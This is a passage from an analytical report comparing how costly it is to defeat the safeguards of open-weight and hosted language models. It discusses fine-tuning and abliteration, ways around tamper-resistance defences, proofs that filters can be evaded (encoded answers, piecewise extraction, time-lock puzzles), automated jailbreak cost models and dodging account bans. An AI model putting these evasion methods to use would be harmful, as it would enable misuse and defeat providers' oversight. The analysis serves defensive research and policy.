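The result also bears on data filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This doesn't contradict Deep Ignorance, because halving the data is much milder than removing a subject. But knowing that a developer filtered its training data is little help in estimating the price of an attack unless the developer also reports how much knowledge was left.

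OpenAI had an interest in finding the model safe to release, and its comparison with rival open-weight models is uneven because it did not give them the same extra training. Still, OpenAI had better tools and more experienced staff than most attackers could assemble. The finding that this work added little applies to one model in 2025, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. It doesn't show how much the same effort would add to GLM-5.3, which starts from a much higher level in computer security.

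## Is the gap fundamental or a temporary state of the art?

The statement that open-weight models are easier to misuse than hosted ones combines three claims: that defeating the safeguards costs less when the attacker has the weights, that it costs much less, and that the difference will grow. The first claim can be settled by logic. The size of the difference depends on how much work developers have put into their safeguards so far, and whether it grows depends partly on how much they put in from now on.

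### What the weights guarantee an attacker

Z.ai offers GLM-5.3 both through an API and as a download, so the two routes can lead to the same model. Any jailbreak that works through the API should also work on a private copy, and the holder of the weights can use fine-tuning and abliteration as well. Leaving out the cost of running the model,

price with the weights ≤ price without them.

This inequality holds however good safeguards become, so the direction of the gap is fundamental. But it compares two releases of the same model. A hosted model can still be cheaper to misuse than a different, open-weight one, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in some of the earlier comparisons. The two releases can also cost the same to misuse. If a simple cover story defeats the hosted version, the attacker gains little from having the weights.

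Casper and colleagues write that researchers have studied the defences for open-weight models less than those for hosted ones, and they list 16 technical problems to work on. Attackers will always have more options against open-weight models, but the shortage of research can be fixed.

Some of the present gap comes from how much effort developers put into safeguards. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told The Cognitive Revolution that his team has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak an open-weight model, compared with weeks for the best hosted ones. He thinks developers of open-weight models could make jailbreaks harder by copying the refusal training already used for hosted models. That would narrow the gap for attackers who only send messages, but it would not stop anyone from altering the weights.

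### A target that does not change

Let A(t) be the set of attacks known at time t that work on a particular file of weights. The lowest known price of defeating its safeguards is

P(t) = the smallest cost among the attacks in A(t).

An open-weight model's file never changes, so an attack that works on it today will still work in ten years. The set of attacks, A(t), can only grow, so the lowest price of an attack, P(t), can only fall. The provider of a hosted model can remove attacks from the set by blocking them, so the lowest price can also rise.

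Researchers keep developing new attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking research from 2022 to August 2026, lists 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences. Many of the older attacks probably fail against current hosted models, but they still work on every downloaded model they ever worked on.

Later tests of two defences from the previous section illustrate how the effort needed to defeat a safeguard can fall after release. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked models protected by earlier methods, using standard fine-tuning with a range of ordinary settings. They counted the training steps each model needed to answer more than 60% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly. An undefended Llama 3.1 8B took about 10 steps at the fastest setting. A model protected by TAR took about 66, and the Deep Ignorance model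 with the stricter data filter took about 126.

Six months earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had described their filtered models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps. The two teams may have used different training text and step sizes, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Still, 126 steps would cost well under a dollar on the assumptions in the previous section. None of the earlier defences withstood every setting that Rosati and colleagues tried.

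The fixed-target argument assumes constant prices for computing and labour. If GPU rental prices double, so does the computing part of an attack's cost. The argument also applies to only one release at a time. A developer can learn from attacks on one model and make the next one harder to alter, so the cost of an attack could rise with each generation while it falls for every model whose weights are already public.

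An attacker's search may not be entirely private either. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Many of them would have to rent hardware, and a cloud company can ask for proof of identity. That check is weaker than a model provider's monitoring, because the cloud company may never see the prompts and the attacker can choose among many companies.

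Tse and colleagues argue for more cautious limits on capability before an open release than before a hosted one, because a developer can't add controls after publishing the weights.

### The ceiling on tamper resistance

However well a developer protects the weights, an attacker can teach the model the missing ability again or train a new model. The price of getting the ability is therefore at most

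min(cheapest known attack, cost of teaching the ability again, cost of training from scratch).

Gleave guessed that restoring knowledge a developer had filtered out might take hundreds of billions of tokens. On the earlier assumptions, 100 billion tokens would cost about $33,000 in computing for a model of GLM-5.3's size. Nobody has tested his guess on a model that large, and the 126-step result on a small model suggests that the true cost could be far lower. He put training a model from scratch at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, though he estimated about $2 million for a run with a 120-billion-parameter model.

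The ceiling also falls as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. If we assume that the cost of training a given model halves every year, a model that costs $50 million today would cost about $1.6 million in five years. A tamper-resistant safeguard can delay the misuse of a particular model, but it can't keep that misuse expensive indefinitely.

Teaching a model an ability is hardest when the model lacks the knowledge and the knowledge is difficult to find elsewhere. Control over the model's computations can't unlock something the model never learned, so the attacker needs the right text and somebody who can judge it, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest could cost tens of thousands of dollars. If nobody has published the text, the attacker may have to do the research. A filtered open-weight model could then cost more to misuse than a hosted model that has the knowledge and weak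 safeguards. The inequality still holds, because putting the same filtered model behind an API would not make it easier to attack.

How often this case arises depends on the subject. Filtering works better for facts than for attitudes (see the previous section), but Casper and colleagues note that it has failed for some narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also ask whether a model could piece together a dangerous ability from text that passed the filter.

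Defences that slow down fine-tuning face a mathematical limit. SpecDef, a defence built by Rosati and colleagues, makes a model's errors very sensitive to small changes in its weights without changing its answers. The attacker then has to make changes so tiny that they have almost no effect, because larger ones ruin the model. At high enough strength, SpecDef defeated all the ordinary fine-tuning they tried.

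They then proved that an attacker with enough expertise can undo the defence by making the model larger. If M measures how strongly the defence has stretched the weights, a model k times the size can bring M down to

M^(1/k).

Suppose M is one million. Doubling the model's size reduces M to 1,000, and tripling the size reduces M to 100. To make the attacker use a model six times the original size instead of three times, the developer has to square M, from a million to a trillion. The attacker's costs therefore grow much more slowly than the strength of the defence.

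The proof covers defences that work by slowing training, under standard assumptions about how neural networks behave. It doesn't include the cost of finding training text. Rosati and colleagues call for research on other kinds of defence, but they still see a use for SpecDef against accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to defeat it.

### Theoretical limits on filters

The first argument that the gap is temporary is that hosting alone evidently doesn't make an attack expensive. AISI's testers needed only ten minutes to jailbreak one leading system, and some hosted models still cost a few hundred dollars to jailbreak in 2026. No one has proved that defeating a hosted safeguard has a minimum cost, and the $14,200 bound from Timm and colleagues covers only attacks of the kind they tried.

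*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses Rice's theorem to prove that no filter can perfectly separate malicious code from harmless code. The theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they say the long struggle to detect computer viruses shows how hard the problem is in practice.

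Another proof applies to answers of limited length. Suppose a user can get the model to encode its answers, and only the user knows the code. Any harmless-looking answer could then stand for a harmful one. A filter that examines only the answer can't rule this out, so it has to block everything or allow everything.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any code without mistakes and that the filter has no information about the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result doesn't cover a filter that examines requests and answers together, as Anthropic's exchange classifiers do.

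An attacker can also split a harmful task into questions that look harmless and combine the answers. A filter that judges each exchange separately can't prevent this. Glukhov and colleagues consider the extreme case of a filter that permits only two answers. A user could still extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, as long as the filter lets the requests through. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 exchanges. If the provider allowed each customer 100 exchanges a day, that would take 80 days.

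In ordinary cases, the attacker has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together, which Glukhov and colleagues consider a strong requirement. Gleave argues that developers have worked hard to make models that can follow long projects, and that an attacker who has to split a project into small questions loses much of that benefit.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that are much cheaper to run than the model they protect. The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which a sender can create quickly but which nobody else can open without a set amount of computing:

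1. The attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle, and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary.
2. The filter doesn't have enough computing time to open the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.
3. The model has enough computing time. It opens the puzzle and answers the request.

The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that commercial models behave this way. The model has to recover the hidden puzzle and act on it. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses which once looked contrived have led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million from a system built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

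Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check the model's answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. This limit covers answers whose harm nobody can recognise by examining them. Known steps in making a weapon are easier for a classifier to detect.

Both results assume that time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe, and they apply only to filters outside the model. Anthropic's newest safeguards include a probe that reads the model's internal activations, so the proofs don't cover the whole system. But Gleave warns that if several safeguards rely on the same activations, one trick may defeat them all. If he could have only one safeguard, he would monitor the model's written reasoning and its answer, because a jailbroken model usually still writes about the harmful thing it is going to do.

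Neither paper gives a price. A filter can be imperfect in theory whether the cheapest attack costs $100 or $100 million.

### What a provider can do besides filtering

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A hosted provider can apply these even when a filter fails, and can look for patterns across conversations that each appear harmless.

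Gleave is more optimistic about hosted models. He worked on attacks against machine-learning systems for a decade and long expected attackers to keep winning, but he now thinks defenders have the advantage in one area, preventing models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many exchanges. An attacker only has to change one label to fool an image classifier, often with noise that people can't see. Getting useful help from a jailbroken model is harder because the attacker has to keep it answering for thousands of tokens without setting off any of the safeguards.

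He makes two large exceptions. Determined experts can still find universal jailbreaks for every model, so current safeguards may not stop a state. He is also pessimistic about requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses, since a provider that blocks them all also blocks defenders. When OpenAI investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face, it had to use an open-weight model because hosted models refused to help with the analysis.

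Providers' ability to repair safeguards supports Gleave's view. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but a provider can retrain a separate classifier cheaply. Gleave compares a jailbreak to a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker can use one quietly against a few targets, but heavy use attracts attention and leads to a fix.

Account bans are less effective today. Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to create Claude accounts, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has one, and he points to markets that resell access. He suggests a minimum deposit of perhaps $500, which would make replacement accounts expensive without requiring proof of identity. Companies that resell several providers' models could also pass on an anonymous identifier for each customer, so a provider could recognise someone who keeps triggering its safeguards.

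### Attackers that search automatically

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each confirmed that the attack it describes was the first fully automated one they knew of to defeat the classifiers tested.

Suppose an automated search needs q queries at c dollars each, and the provider bans an account after b queries. If each new account costs a dollars, the search costs

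q × (c + a ÷ b).

If an attacker needs 50,000 queries at two cents each and a new $10 account every 500 queries, the total is $2,000 (these figures are invented). If each account also requires a $500 deposit, which pays for queries and which the provider keeps if it bans the account, the attacker pays $51,000 for the same 100 accounts, about 25 times as much. The provider can raise the cost further by detecting the search sooner. On a private copy of an open-weight model, the attacker pays only for computing.

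Automation could also reduce the expertise needed to alter open weights. Gleave says that FAR.AI usually takes at least a few weeks to get a new open-weight model working with its fine-tuning systems. An AI agent that could do this engineering would shorten that time. Nobody appears to have published what it costs to have an agent remove the safeguards from one of the largest models without expert help.

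Developers can also automate their work. Gleave mentions that OpenAI uses self-play, in which models attack one another to produce material for safety training. A hosted provider can use the results to protect a model already in use, but an open-weight developer can use them only for the next release. Attackers can use better tools on the old weights immediately, so automation favours them against open-weight models that are already published.

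The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones without facing the provider's controls and monitoring. Gleave says that transferring attacks this way has become less effective as companies' training methods have diverged.

### Hardware that runs weights without revealing them

A developer could let people run a model on their own machines without letting them read or change its weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes hardware enclaves, protected areas built into some processors. The chip encrypts data before it leaves the processor, using secret keys the manufacturer built in. Software outside the enclave can't read what is inside, and a remote user can check that the enclave is genuine and runs the expected program.

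The paper proposes enclaves mainly to protect weights from people who break into a developer's servers. Anyone who stole a hosted model's weights would have the same options as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model.

*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes related approaches. In one, called TaylorMLP, the developer publishes a mathematical transformation of part of the weights. This obscures the original numbers but still lets people run the model exactly, and the developer can make it run more slowly. Another approach ties a model to circuits that work only in a particular configuration. Developers could also use *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, or *split inference*, in which the user's computer runs part of the model and the developer's runs the rest.

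The table assumes that each form of protection works as intended.

| Arrangement | Can people run the model without the developer's servers? | Can they change the weights? | Can the developer keep a classifier attached? | Can the developer repair the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary open weights | Yes | Yes | No | Only for users who install the update |
| Weights locked in hardware | Yes, on approved hardware | No, unless the lock allows it | Yes, if the classifier is inside the lock | Yes, if the hardware requires updates |
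| Split inference | No | Only the user's part | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted model | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Locked hardware would prevent abliteration and unrestricted fine-tuning, but users could still try jailbreaks, unobserved unless the hardware reported back to the developer. The cost of an attack would then depend on how well the refusal training and the attached classifier resisted jailbreaks, and on the cost of breaking the lock.

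Casper and colleagues do not count hardware locking, split inference or homomorphic encryption as open-weight release in the traditional sense, because users can't run the full model independently. They think these methods might be useful as a stage before full release, while the developer watches for problems. They doubt that homomorphic encryption is practical for the largest models, and they expect hardware locking to remain a niche solution. Locking the weights would narrow the gap in attack difficulty between hosted and open-weight models by removing the access that makes a model open, which would also prevent much of the research and adaptation that people want open weights for.

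### Better filtering and the direction of the gap

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers who publish weights should invest in safeguards that still work after the model is modified. It calls methods such as TAR promising but still at an early stage, which suggests that defeating safeguards need not stay as cheap as it is now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends filtering training data, but adds that researchers still don't know how to estimate rigorously what a model could do after realistic tampering.

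Better filtering could raise the cost of misusing future open-weight models from a few dollars to tens of thousands, even if Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. Attackers could still bring down the cost for each model after its release.

Once a hosted model and an open-weight model are both available, the gap between them will tend to widen if the hosted model's provider keeps improving its safeguards. The gap can shrink if the provider stops, or if attackers' tools improve faster than the safeguards. It is harder to predict how the gap will change from one generation of models to the next, because developers of open-weight models have barely begun to use the methods they have. Gleave says companies avoid changing the early stage of training because it is the most expensive and a mistake there could spoil the whole model. FAR.AI plans to test filtering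 on near-copies of an existing Nvidia model, at about $100,000 per run.

He also describes *gradient routing*, a training method that concentrates dangerous abilities in one removable part of a model. A developer could publish the rest and share that part only with vetted users, who could run it on their own hardware. Attackers who downloaded the public version would have to teach it the missing abilities, but anyone who obtained the restricted part could copy it and pass it on.
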